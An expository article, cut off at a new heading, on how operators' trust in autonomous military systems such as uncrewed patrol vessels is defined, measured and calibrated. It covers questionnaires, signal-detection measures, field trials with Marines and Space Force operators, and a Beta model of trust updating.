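# Operator Trust in Autonomous Military Systems: The Effects of Observability and Task Complexity

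## What calibrated trust means, and the terms used to study it

Operators of autonomous military systems supervise machines that navigate, search, classify what their sensors detect and, in some cases, select targets. The operator decides when to accept the machine's decisions and when to check them, override them or switch the machine off. Researchers study how operators make these choices and how well the choices match what the machine can do. Much of the theory comes from civilian work on autopilots, ship navigation and process plants. Armed forces have adopted it as they field more uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels.

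An operator in a control room ashore might supervise an uncrewed patrol vessel whose software detects a contact (an unidentified object at sea) and classifies it as a fishing boat. The operator can accept the classification and let the patrol continue, reject it, or check it by steering closer for a camera image, which takes time and may reveal the vessel's position. The operator must decide without feeling the vessel's motion or having the view that a crew on board would have. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists this loss of "ship sense" among the problems of remote operation. It also describes a staffing concept in which one operator watches up to six ships in quiet open sea, spending about ten minutes an hour on each.

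In *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) use the term "trust calibration" decision for a supervisor's choice, in each case, to accept or override the machine. They credit the idea to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

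*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See distinguished these meanings using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting, checking, overriding or switching off the machine.

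Trust is only one influence on whether operators rely on a machine. They may trust it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. An operator watching six vessels might accept the label "fishing boat" because there is no time for a second look, or because the radar track had already suggested a fishing boat. Recording only the acceptance would therefore reveal little about the operator's trust.

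Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) defines it as the system's real competency, given the authority people have granted it and the consequences of what it may do. That competency exists whether or not anyone can measure it. It also depends on conditions, so a classifier's trustworthiness varies with weather and traffic. MITRE concludes that trust should not exceed trustworthiness, which is sound but guards only against trusting the system too much, not too little. An operator who rejected every classification would follow this rule but make the vessel useless.

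This kind of trust is also one-way. Lee and See note that a machine has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers, and that it lacks the mutual awareness two people have of each other's trust. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) uses a reasoned scenario, rather than a trial, to suggest that one-way trust in an uncrewed ground vehicle, within defined bounds, may be enough if the vehicle stays reliable and humans keep oversight.

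### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while a person uses an AI system, writes the mismatch as a signed gap:

Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the human's trust, M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness on the same scale, and Δ is the difference H − M. The person overtrusts the machine if Δ is above a threshold τ and undertrusts it if Δ is below −τ. Anything in between counts as well calibrated. The designer chooses τ, and a smaller value suits riskier work.

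A gap computed over all conditions at once can mislead badly. Suppose that the vessel's classifier is right 95% of the time in open water and 70% of the time in clutter, where rocks, waves and small craft crowd the sensors, and that the vessel meets equal numbers of contacts in each. Its overall accuracy is (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5%. Now compare three operators, treating the accuracy that each expects as a stand-in for trust. (This is a simplification, since an expectation is strictly a belief on which trust rests.)

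| Accuracy the operator expects | Gap in open water | Gap in clutter | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.5% everywhere | −12.5 points | +12.5 points | 0 |
| 85% in open water, 60% in clutter | −10 points | −10 points | −10 points |
| 95% in open water, 70% in clutter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator who expects 82.5% accuracy everywhere is right on average but trusts the machine too little in open water and too much in clutter. This operator's trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability, because it stays the same when the machine's accuracy changes by 25 points. The operator in the middle row has the opposite problem, with trust that changes by the same 25 points but is 10 points too low in both places.

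Poor resolution can be the more harmful of these two faults. Suppose there are 1,000 contacts in open water and 1,000 in clutter, the operator has time to check half of the 2,000, and a check always reveals the truth. The classifier makes 50 errors in open water and 300 in clutter. An operator who expects the same accuracy everywhere has no reason to favour either, so spreads the checks evenly and catches about 175 of the 350 errors. The pessimist in the middle row knows that the classifier is worse in clutter, checks all the contacts there, and catches 300.

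Lee and See add a related property, specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it applies to particular parts of a system, as when an operator trusts the vessel's navigation but doubts its classifier. It has temporal specificity when it changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment, for example as the vessel leaves open water for a crowded strait.

An operator who knows both accuracy figures exactly still doesn't know whether the classifier is right in a particular case. Cancro and colleagues observe that a supervisor who knows a machine was 99% accurate in testing cannot tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether the case resembles those used in testing. Calibrated trust also doesn't determine whether the operator should accept the classifier's answer. If the operator, working from the same sensor picture, would be right only 60%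 of the time in clutter, then relying on a classifier with 70% accuracy is still better when a check is impossible. Cancro and colleagues propose that supervisors accept the machine's answer when it is likely to do better than they would, and reject it when it is likely to do worse.

The standard terms for failures of reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Cancro and colleagues give a military example, the Patriot missile system's downing of a British jet. Disuse is neglect or underuse of a machine that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley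 also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target event is. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile and an alarm goes off for 5% of harmless ones, the operator hears about 50 false alarms for each true one. An operator who starts to ignore that alarm is therefore only slightly wrong about how reliable it is.

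Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always. For example, standing orders to check every contact would keep an operator who overtrusts the system from misusing it.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question whether calibration is the right target. They argue that it presupposes a correct answer that someone can know, a stable standard for judging the machine, and a decision whose goals and options are already fixed. They accept the concept for well-defined problems but object to its spread beyond them. They also reject the reply that it only needs a better formal basis in decision theory, because such formal treatments assume known utilities and an optimal benchmark, and so work only when the problem is already settled. The objection does not apply to contact classification, since the contact either is a fishing boat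 or is not, even if the operator never finds out. It does apply to deciding whether the vessel should shadow the contact, withdraw or wait, because nobody can state the machine's accuracy as a figure like 70% without first agreeing what the mission is worth. Findings about calibration may not carry over to such choices.

### Automation and autonomy

Most of these terms come from research on automation, but the systems now in question are often described as autonomous. In its summer study on autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines an automated system as one that follows prescriptive rules and permits no deviation. An autonomous system composes and selects among courses of action to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) treats the difference more as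 one of degree, with extra sensors and more complex software extending automated behaviour to a wider range of conditions. This view probably describes fielded systems better, and the Board itself concedes that no machine is autonomous in the strict sense. But the Board's distinction matters for operators, who can work out what an automated system will do next if they know its rules, but depend much more on what they can observe when a system selects its own course of action.

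### Observability

Observability is how far an operator can learn the machine's state, reasoning and results from the information available. State includes position, fuel and sensor health, such as whether there is salt on the camera lens. Reasoning is how the software got from sensor data to a label such as "fishing boat". Results are how its decisions turn out, and at sea these are often the hardest to learn, because a contact may sail over the horizon without anyone finding out what it was. An operator can therefore know the vessel's condition fully and still have almost no evidence of how accurate its classifications are.

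The distinction matters because trust has several bases. Lee and See group them as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether they intended the present use). Operators can judge performance most directly from the system's results and process most directly from its reasoning, but they mostly have to learn its purpose from training. People also infer one basis from another, for example by guessing from a run of good results that the method is sound.

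The term "observability" came into this field from work on human-machine teams. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) define it as making the pertinent aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others. The definition includes others' ability to notice and interpret the signals. They pair observability with predictability, which lets teammates plan around each other's actions, and directability, the ability to influence what a teammate does. The ideas go back to Klein and colleagues, who in 2004 listed ten challenges in making automation a team player and called for machines that reveal their status and intentions. To show what happens without observability, Johnson and colleagues cite a field study of scientists who commanded a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch it carry out their commands, so they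 lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. Johnson and colleagues say designers should aim for sufficient observability rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

Observability is broader than transparency, which is the information that designers build a machine to show. An operator may also learn about the vessel from a patrol aircraft overhead, or from cues that no designer put there. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerisation took those cues away.

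The Defense Science Board counts low observability, predictability, directability and auditability together as one of six barriers to trust in autonomous systems. Auditability is its addition to the trio: the machine must keep an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions. The other barriers are these:

- Machines sense and process the world differently from people, and so may work from different assumptions about it.
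- They may fail to register their own faults, changes around them, or the fact that they have left the conditions they were designed for.
- Operator and machine may pursue different goals, as in airliner accidents of the 1990s where the crew was trying to land and the flight computer was executing a go-around.
- Interfaces can be too slow for urgent work.
- Systems that learn outgrow the tests they passed before entering service.

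The list is a panel's judgement based on briefings, not on measurements of trust. It also mixes problems that make a vessel less trustworthy with problems that hide its weaknesses from the operator. A vessel that cannot detect a failing sensor is less trustworthy and needs better engineering. If the operator is the one who cannot see the failure, the vessel may be no worse than before, but the operator can just as easily trust it too much as too little. The Defense Science Board allows for this when it warns that over-trust and under-trust both lead to misapplication. The problem is worse in military use because an adversary who deceives the sensors can make the machine less trustworthy without any outward sign.

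### Task complexity

*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) divides complexity into three dimensions. Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and pieces of information in a task, so a task with thirty contacts has more of it than a task with one. Coordinative complexity concerns how those elements depend on each other, as when two boats make sense only as a pair towing one net. Dynamic complexity concerns how the elements and their relations change over time.

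Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, compared how 294 university students controlled four simulated systems. Their results suggest that the total number of variables or relationships is the wrong measure of task complexity, and that the largest number of dependencies affecting any single output is a more promising one. By that measure, eight contacts that manoeuvre in response to each other could make a more complex picture than thirty that sail independently. However, the study tested students on abstract systems, so its results may not apply to operators on a watch floor.

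Complexity is distinct from difficulty, workload and stakes. Difficulty, as Beckmann and Goode use the word, is a person's own experience of a task's complexity, so the same strait is harder for a novice than for a veteran. Workload is the demand on an operator's attention and time. It usually rises with complexity, but a second operator or a better display can reduce it even if the strait stays just as crowded. The U.S. Air Force lists workload and calibrated trust as separate challenges. An operator's trust can be well or badly calibrated whether the operator is busy or idle. Stakes are the consequences of an error. A single contact in open water is a simple task even if the vessel is armed and a mistake would kill a crew.

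Task complexity makes changes in trust hard to interpret. Clutter makes the operator's task more complex, but it also cuts the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70%, so a fall in the operator's trust may be appropriate. If a study reports only the fall, readers cannot tell whether complexity impaired the operator's judgement or the operator correctly trusted the classifier less.

A level of trust alone does not show whether that trust is calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still records trust as a single overall self-report, usually by questionnaire, although calibration is a relation between trust and actual capability under the conditions that users meet. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot had the lowest task success rate, about 33%, and the highest mean trust, about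 73 points. The scenario with a high workload had lower trust, about 61 points, and the smallest calibration error. The "people" in that study were software agents following programmed rules, so the results are not evidence of how operators behave, but they do show how high trust can accompany poor performance. For the operator ashore, the important questions are whether trust falls when the classifier drops from 95% to 70% and rises when it recovers, and how observability and task complexity affect that adjustment.

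## How trust is measured in laboratories, field tests and service

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They ask operators about it, or infer it from what operators do and how their bodies respond. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 proposed measures for AI and autonomous systems. Most of these measure only the level of trust. Assessing whether that trust is well calibrated also requires a measure of the machine's trustworthiness, which is usually harder to obtain.

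### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Jian scale, described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. To develop the scale, the researchers first had seven graduate students of linguistics or English sort 138 words by whether they related to trust, and took more words from the students' own descriptions of trust. Another 120 students then rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 participants compared 30 of the words in pairs and rated how similar each pair was. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote the 12 statements from these groups.

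These participants judged words and did not operate a machine. The scale therefore captures what English speakers associate with trust, which is a sensible starting point but doesn't show that a high score goes with any particular use of a machine. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension because ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed in the word study (correlations of about −0.95). But later factor analyses of completed questionnaires have found two correlated factors, one for trust and one for distrust, which a single total score hides. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, also raised the concern that the survey itself may bias people's answers.

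Words like "deceptive" also suit people better than classifiers. A lecture abstract in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* gives existing scales' tendency to treat systems as if they were human as one reason for a new scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US Department of Defense, developed TOAST with defence testing in mind. It has nine statements, again rated from 1 to 7, of which four concern understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five concern performance ("The system performs consistently"). The understanding items measure what operators think they understand, so an operator with a confident but wrong picture of the machine would score well on them.

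Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the first validation of TOAST in 2020, using one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both samples, the answers formed the expected two factors, and the factor scores predicted scores on related concepts. These results are good evidence that the statements belong together, but they don't show whether TOAST predicts what operators do.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested the TOAST trust questionnaire with 294 online workers, who sorted pictures of live cartridges and empty casings. A simulated aid called Helper was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% of the time for the rest. In the first round, participants could overrule Helper on every item. In the second, they decided in advance whether they or Helper would sort the next four items. Each error carried a penalty, which ranged from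 1 to 100 points. As they should, TOAST scores fell after the first round among people with the 60% Helper and did not change significantly among people with the 90% one. After the second round, scores fell in both groups, although Helper was no less accurate than before. The final scores barely correlated with the measure of reliance (r = −0.03).

That last result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it looks. Reliance was measured by how sharply a participant turned to manual sorting as the penalties rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, so the measure reflects sensitivity to stakes more than how much a person relied on the aid. The sample is also a problem, because 120 of the 419 people who started quit, most of them from the groups that had received an explanation of how Helper worked. TOAST can apparently detect a large difference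 in performance on a simple task, but the evidence does not yet support using it to predict reliance.

Scores on the Jian scale also did not predict how much 17 Army aviators used automation in a simulator experiment (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*).

Some researchers have written trust questions for a particular job. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argued that general questionnaires miss what matters about weapons in battle. With advice from soldiers at West Point, they drafted questions that compared a machine with a human "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. One of the four factors in their factor analysis made little sense, and they concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not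 be a clear measure of trust. They suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, reported that tying questions to the machine and task made pilot results easier to interpret, but also found signs that respondents had copied and pasted their answers.

### Ratings, behaviour and physiological signals

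A questionnaire of nine or twelve items is too long to repeat every few minutes, so researchers who want to follow trust over time often use a single question, such as "How much do you trust the system now?", answered from 0 to 100. Repeated ratings could show whether the patrol vessel operator's trust drops as the vessel enters clutter and recovers afterwards. They can't show whether the operator has lost trust in the classifier, the navigation or both, unless each has its own question. Each question also interrupts the watch and may prompt the operator to scrutinise a machine they would otherwise have left alone.

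Trust ratings can also differ from people's choices. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020) describes an experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder in which participants compared search plans from software that people had helped to train with plans from software trained without human help. Participants chose the plans from the human-trained software more often, but gave them lower trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 100.

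Behaviour avoids the problem of what people say about themselves. Ranes and colleagues recommend five behavioural measures for military aviation:

- compliance, meaning that the operator follows the machine's recommendation;
- delegation, in which the operator hands over a task they could do manually;
- intervention, in which the operator overrides the machine;
- reliance in a narrow sense, in which the operator makes no attempt to override it, even when it errs;
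- response time after a prompt or alert.

Software can log all of these without interrupting anyone. For a vessel's operator, it would make sense to log checks as well, because a check is neither acceptance nor rejection.

A log does not show why an operator acted. A busy operator may accept a label without trusting it, and an operator on a quiet night may check often without distrusting the machine, because checking takes little effort. To separate trust from these influences, a researcher has to vary the conditions or ask the operator afterwards.

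Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator, but they are the least direct measure of trust. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of their analysis of trust, because the physiological measures they considered suitable for aviation track arousal, which is closer to stress. An operator's pulse may rise because a classifier seems unreliable, or because a reliable classifier has just found something hostile. Eye tracking is more informative when it records where operators look, since this shows how closely they monitor the machine, but researchers need other evidence to determine why operators are looking.

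### Calculating calibration

Suppose the vessel's classifier labels 100 contacts as either "fishing boat" or "not a fishing boat", and someone later establishes that 80 of the labels were correct. The operator had accepted 76 of the correct labels and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Operator rejects | 4 | 8 | 12 |
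| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is (76 + 12) / 100 = 88%, which is 8 points above the classifier's 80% accuracy. This gap is not a reliable measure of overtrust, because it doesn't depend on which labels the operator accepted. An operator who accepted 80 labels at random would have a gap of zero, but would on average accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

The columns are more useful than the total because they separate under-reliance from over-reliance. The operator under-relied on the classifier by rejecting 4 of its 80 correct labels (5%) and over-relied on it by accepting 12 of its 20 wrong labels (60%).

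Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two acceptance rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.4

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.95) is the point with 95% of the area under the curve to its left. An operator who accepted right and wrong labels equally often would have a d′ of 0. The method also measures bias, a general leaning towards one response, separately from sensitivity. Bias here is −(1.645 + 0.253) / 2 ≈ −0.95, and the negative sign means the operator leans towards accepting. Both calculations rest on the assumption that the operator's evidence is normally distributed for right and wrong labels, with the same spread for each.

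Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong label gives the right one. The operator and classifier together are right about 76 + 8 = 84 contacts, four more than the classifier alone. An operator who accepted 88 labels at random would have the same acceptance rate, but the total would fall to about 73, which is worse than the classifier alone.

A low d′ may reflect blind trust, or it may only mean that the display gave the operator nothing to distinguish a right label from a wrong one. Pooling conditions can have the opposite effect and overstate how well an operator tells the two apart. The classifier from the previous section is right 95% of the time in open water and 70% in clutter. With equal numbers of contacts in each, an operator who accepts every label in open water and a random half in clutter has a pooled d′ of about 0.6, despite being unable to tell right labels from wrong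 ones in either place. The pooled figure reflects resolution between conditions, which is useful, but it does not measure judgement of individual contacts. Analysts should therefore calculate d′ for each condition as well as overall.

None of these figures shows whether the classifier changed the operator's mind. An operator who accepts a wrong label may have switched from a correct answer or may have made the same mistake independently. Two further measures separate these possibilities, but they require the operator to answer before seeing the machine's advice:

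Relative AI reliance = cases where the operator switched from a wrong answer to the machine's right one / all cases where the operator was wrong at first and the machine was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the operator kept a right answer against the machine's wrong one / all cases where the operator was right at first and the machine was wrong

If an operator's first answer was wrong for 20 of the 80 contacts that the classifier got right, and the operator then switched to the classifier's answer on 16 of them, relative AI reliance is 16 / 20 = 80%. On the 20 contacts that the classifier got wrong, one operator might initially label 10 correctly and keep 8 of those answers, for a relative self-reliance of 8 / 10 = 80%. Another might initially label 16 correctly and also keep 8, for 8 / 16 = 50%. Both would accept 12 wrong labels, but the first would abandon a correct answer twice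 and the second eight times. The second operator therefore needs help resisting bad advice, while the first mainly needs better evidence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. In 20 of them people decided in more than one step, and 20 used novices. The method suits a laboratory better than a watch floor, where answering before seeing the machine's advice takes up the time the machine is meant to save. Committing to an answer may also make people more reluctant to change it, which would alter the behaviour being measured.

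### What changes outside the laboratory

An experimenter knows the right answers because they wrote them. At sea, a contact may disappear before anyone identifies it, and the contacts that are identified are not a fair sample. Suppose the operator in the table investigates only the 12 rejected contacts. The log would record 8 classifier errors in 12 contacts, or 67%, when the real error rate is 20%. It would omit the 12 wrong labels that the operator accepted, which matter most for measuring overtrust.

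Failures are also rare. Even in the example, where the classifier makes 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% rejection rate runs from about 22% to 61%. Narrowing it to about 10 points either way would take more than 90 wrong labels. A classifier produces that many in about 460 contacts if it is wrong 20% of the time, but in more than 9,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. More are needed if the same few operators make all the decisions, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Testers can plant errors instead, but operators who meet one every few minutes may learn to distrust a machine that is much more reliable in service.

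Few exercises come near those numbers, even for ordinary operations. Razin and Alexander note that tests of the Patriot missile system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features absent from the tests.

Equipment problems and schedules also disrupt tests. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, a large sample for this field, at six events ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing. At one live event, they assigned 18 soldiers to three groups and planned for each group to use an armed drone with a different level of success, but the event ended when all three drones were broken. Because an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, only four of six soldiers could zero its weapon and finish a round of practice. Soldiers should consider breakdowns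 when judging a system's trustworthiness, but these failures ruin planned comparisons between levels of reliability.

Rank and incentives can affect the answers. A lance corporal may hesitate to criticise a robot that senior officers want to buy, or to override one in front of them. Operators may also expect more blame for a mistake made against the machine's advice than for one made by following it. These effects are plausible, but the trials described here did not isolate them. Razin and Alexander identify a clearer conflict of interest among vendors, who gain from maximum trust, while testers should want trust that matches performance. Laboratory incentives are different. The workers who sorted cartridges for Porter and Fealing could earn a bonus of at most one dollar.

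Secrecy limits what other researchers can check. Some of the soldiers' group discussions took place in a classified space, so Mezzacappa and colleagues had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information. In routine service there may be no data. Anderson and Mun (2021), in *Technology Trust*, identify two obstacles to adopting high-risk technology: data about trust gained from experience is lost or never collected, and users refuse to accept new systems without high initial trust.

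### The Camp Lejeune robot trial

In February 2020, researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School tested whether Marines would trust a ground robot more if they believed they had trained it themselves. The trial took place at an urban-warfare training range at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, with 40 infantry Marines ranked from lance corporal to sergeant, most of them in the last week of an advanced course.

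Each Marine first played a video game in which a robot moved through hallways, searched rooms and inspected suspicious objects. Nineteen believed the robot was learning from how they played. The other 21 believed they were learning to work with a robot that engineers had programmed. The Marines then chose between remote control and autonomous mode for a live search of a courtyard and building.

The robot in the trial with Marines had no autonomous mode, and a researcher secretly drove it. U.S. Marines' *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (2020) calls the robot autonomous, but Yurkovich, who wrote his thesis on the trial, explains the deception in full. When Marines chose remote control, the researchers pretended the controller was broken and asked them to use autonomous mode instead.

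During the search, the Marines had the robot's video on one screen and counted red blocks on another, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties. Yurkovich recorded which mode they chose, how fast they counted compared with an earlier baseline, and where they looked. Afterwards, the Marines completed the Jian scale, with its items in random order to reduce bias.

Twelve of the 19 Marines who thought they had trained the robot (63%) chose autonomous mode, compared with 9 of the other 21 (43%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample (p = 0.167). The groups also did not differ significantly in average trust score (4.79 and 4.96 out of 7) or counting speed, and each looked at the robot's screen about 37 times on average. The Marines who believed they were training the robot did spend longer on the game, about 19 minutes compared with 15.

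These results do not rule out an effect of training a robot on trust. Yurkovich planned for 50 participants, enough to detect a fairly large effect, but had only 40 Marines after losing two days to bad weather and their training schedule. Nineteen of them also ended up with a mode they had not chosen, so their later behaviour partly reflects compliance with the researchers.

The gaze data show how hard such measures are to interpret. Yurkovich treated fewer looks at the robot as a sign of more trust, but Marines might also look at it less because they are absorbed in counting blocks or have forgotten about it. Four Marines looked at only one of the two screens throughout the live search, and Yurkovich left them out of the comparison of viewing times.

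For calibration, the trial's main limitation was that it did not vary the robot's reliability or check its findings against a known truth. The trial could compare trust between groups, as intended, but could not show whether either group's trust was justified. A score of 4.8, for example, might have been too high, too low or about right.

### Interviews with Space Force operators

When there are too few operators for an experiment, researchers can interview them in depth. In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work in space domain awareness, the job of finding and tracking objects in orbit. They asked about MACHINA, a prototype that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes. An operator gives it an objective, such as tracking a certain satellite, and the software turns that into observation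 requests for particular telescopes.

The interviewees were three people who test the software during its development, four future users from a Space Force squadron that watches for threats, and an operator from an existing telescope network. This adds up to eight people, but the paper's list of participants has seven. Their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. The researchers held hour-long sessions using cognitive task analysis, which draws out how experts make decisions, partly by asking about times when they had to improvise. The four squadron members spoke as a group in a facility that did not allow recording, so the evidence from their session consists of handwritten notes.

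The analysis produced 22 requirements, many about observability. Operators wanted to know which objectives determined a schedule and why. One asked for a preview that played the schedule forward, because observations often fail for reasons users can't see. Others wanted the history of an object's manoeuvres, and alerts when the system missed an important observation.

The operators also set a limit on what they would delegate. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. Operators may know about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that the software does not. A general trust score would not show this limit, because an operator might rate MACHINA 6 out of 7 for scheduling and still refuse, for good reason, to let it decide which satellite matters most.

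Fitzgerald and colleagues did not test their claim that meeting these requirements would improve trust. They report no trust scores, acceptance rates or comparison with MACHINA's performance. The future users were predicting how they would react to a system still in development. The interviews are best read as a guide to what operators would need to see to judge the software, and so to what a later trial should vary.

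### What an operational test would need to record

The US space agencies have a scheme for deciding when an autonomous system is trusted enough to enter service. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) sets out two nine-level scales, one for the maturity of the technology and one for trust. On the trust scale, the system's performance must be acceptable and understandable to its designer at the lowest levels, then to a tester, and from level 5 to an operator. Operators first judge it in simulation, then in a relevant environment, then in an operational one. Level 8 adds conditions known to cause errors, and level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept and understand the system. The scheme treats high trust in an immature system as over-confidence and low trust in a mature one as under-confidence.

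The scheme usefully separates trust from readiness and requires operators to see the system fail before it can reach the top level. But "acceptable" has no numerical threshold, and a whole community can accept a system that it overtrusts. Hobbs and colleagues expect the criteria to need more research. The levels give a sensible order for gathering evidence, but they do not provide the measurements.

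A test of calibration on the patrol vessel would start with a log of every classification. Each entry would need the software version, the label, any confidence figure, what the operator's display showed at that moment, and whether the operator accepted, rejected or checked the label and how quickly. It should also include the sea state, clutter, number of contacts and the operator's other duties. The log should record standing orders as well, because an operator's checks are not evidence of trust or distrust if the orders require checking every contact.

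The test then needs the correct labels for a random sample of contacts, including ones the operator accepted without checking. A patrol aircraft or a later inspection could supply them, as long as the operator's suspicions do not determine which contacts are checked. In the earlier example, checking a random quarter of the 88 accepted contacts would find about three wrong labels. Multiplying by four would give an estimate of the missing 12, with a wide margin of error. Without such a sample, the top row of the table cannot be filled in.

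On a smaller set of contacts, preferably recorded ones replayed ashore, operators could give their own answer before seeing the classifier's. Testers could then measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance without slowing a live patrol. Replay also lets testers include more classifier errors than a patrol would produce, provided they report these results separately from results at the normal error rate.

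A short trust rating for each function, taken at natural pauses and whenever conditions change, would still help explain the behaviour in the log. If an operator's trust in the classifier falls in clutter but acceptance stays at 88%, the operator has noticed the problem and something else, perhaps workload, is preventing a response. If neither trust nor acceptance changes, the operator may not have noticed. The first case may call for fewer vessels per operator, while better training or a better display might help in the second.

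## How operators revise their trust from what they observe

An operator's trust in a machine changes as they see its results. A simple statistical model, in which the operator counts successes and failures, shows how much they can learn from a given amount of evidence and how missing or misleading evidence distorts what they learn. Experiments show where people follow this model and where they depart from it.

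### Learning from successes and failures

Suppose the operator of the patrol vessel learns the true identity of some of the contacts that the software has classified. After s observed successes and f observed failures, the operator's estimate of the classifier's reliability is:

expected reliability = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The numbers a and b represent the operator's prior belief as imagined successes and failures, counted before any real ones. With a = b = 1, the operator starts with a trust of 0.5 and considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. An operator who has heard good things about the classifier might start with a = 9 and b = 1, a trust of 0.9, and would need to see more failures before doubting it. Statisticians call this a Beta model because the operator's belief follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates.

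The table is an illustration, not data from operators. The classifier is right 90% of the time, and the operator starts from a = b = 1. The last column gives the range that has a 95% probability of containing the classifier's true reliability, given the operator's evidence.

| Evidence | Successes counted | Failures counted | Expected reliability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 outcomes | 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
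| 100 outcomes | 90 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 100 outcomes, half the failures pass as successes | 95 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 outcomes, half the failures pass as successes | 950 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.96 |

Evidence missing at random slows learning. If the vessel meets 100 contacts but the operator learns the identity of only a random 20, the operator is in the top row, with a wide range that more contacts will narrow. Biased evidence is worse because a failure can look like a success, as when the classifier labels a smuggler a fishing boat and it sails over the horizon. After 1,000 contacts, an operator who misses half the failures is more certain than before, but the range no longer includes the true value of 0.90, and more experience of the same kind will not correct this overtrust.

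The same bias also reduces resolution. If half the classifier's failures pass as successes in both open water and clutter, it will appear to be right 97.5% of the time in open water and 85% in clutter, when the true rates are 95% and 70%. A real difference of 25 points then appears to be only 12.5. Investigating only suspicious labels biases the evidence the other way and can lead to undertrust.

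### How people weigh failures

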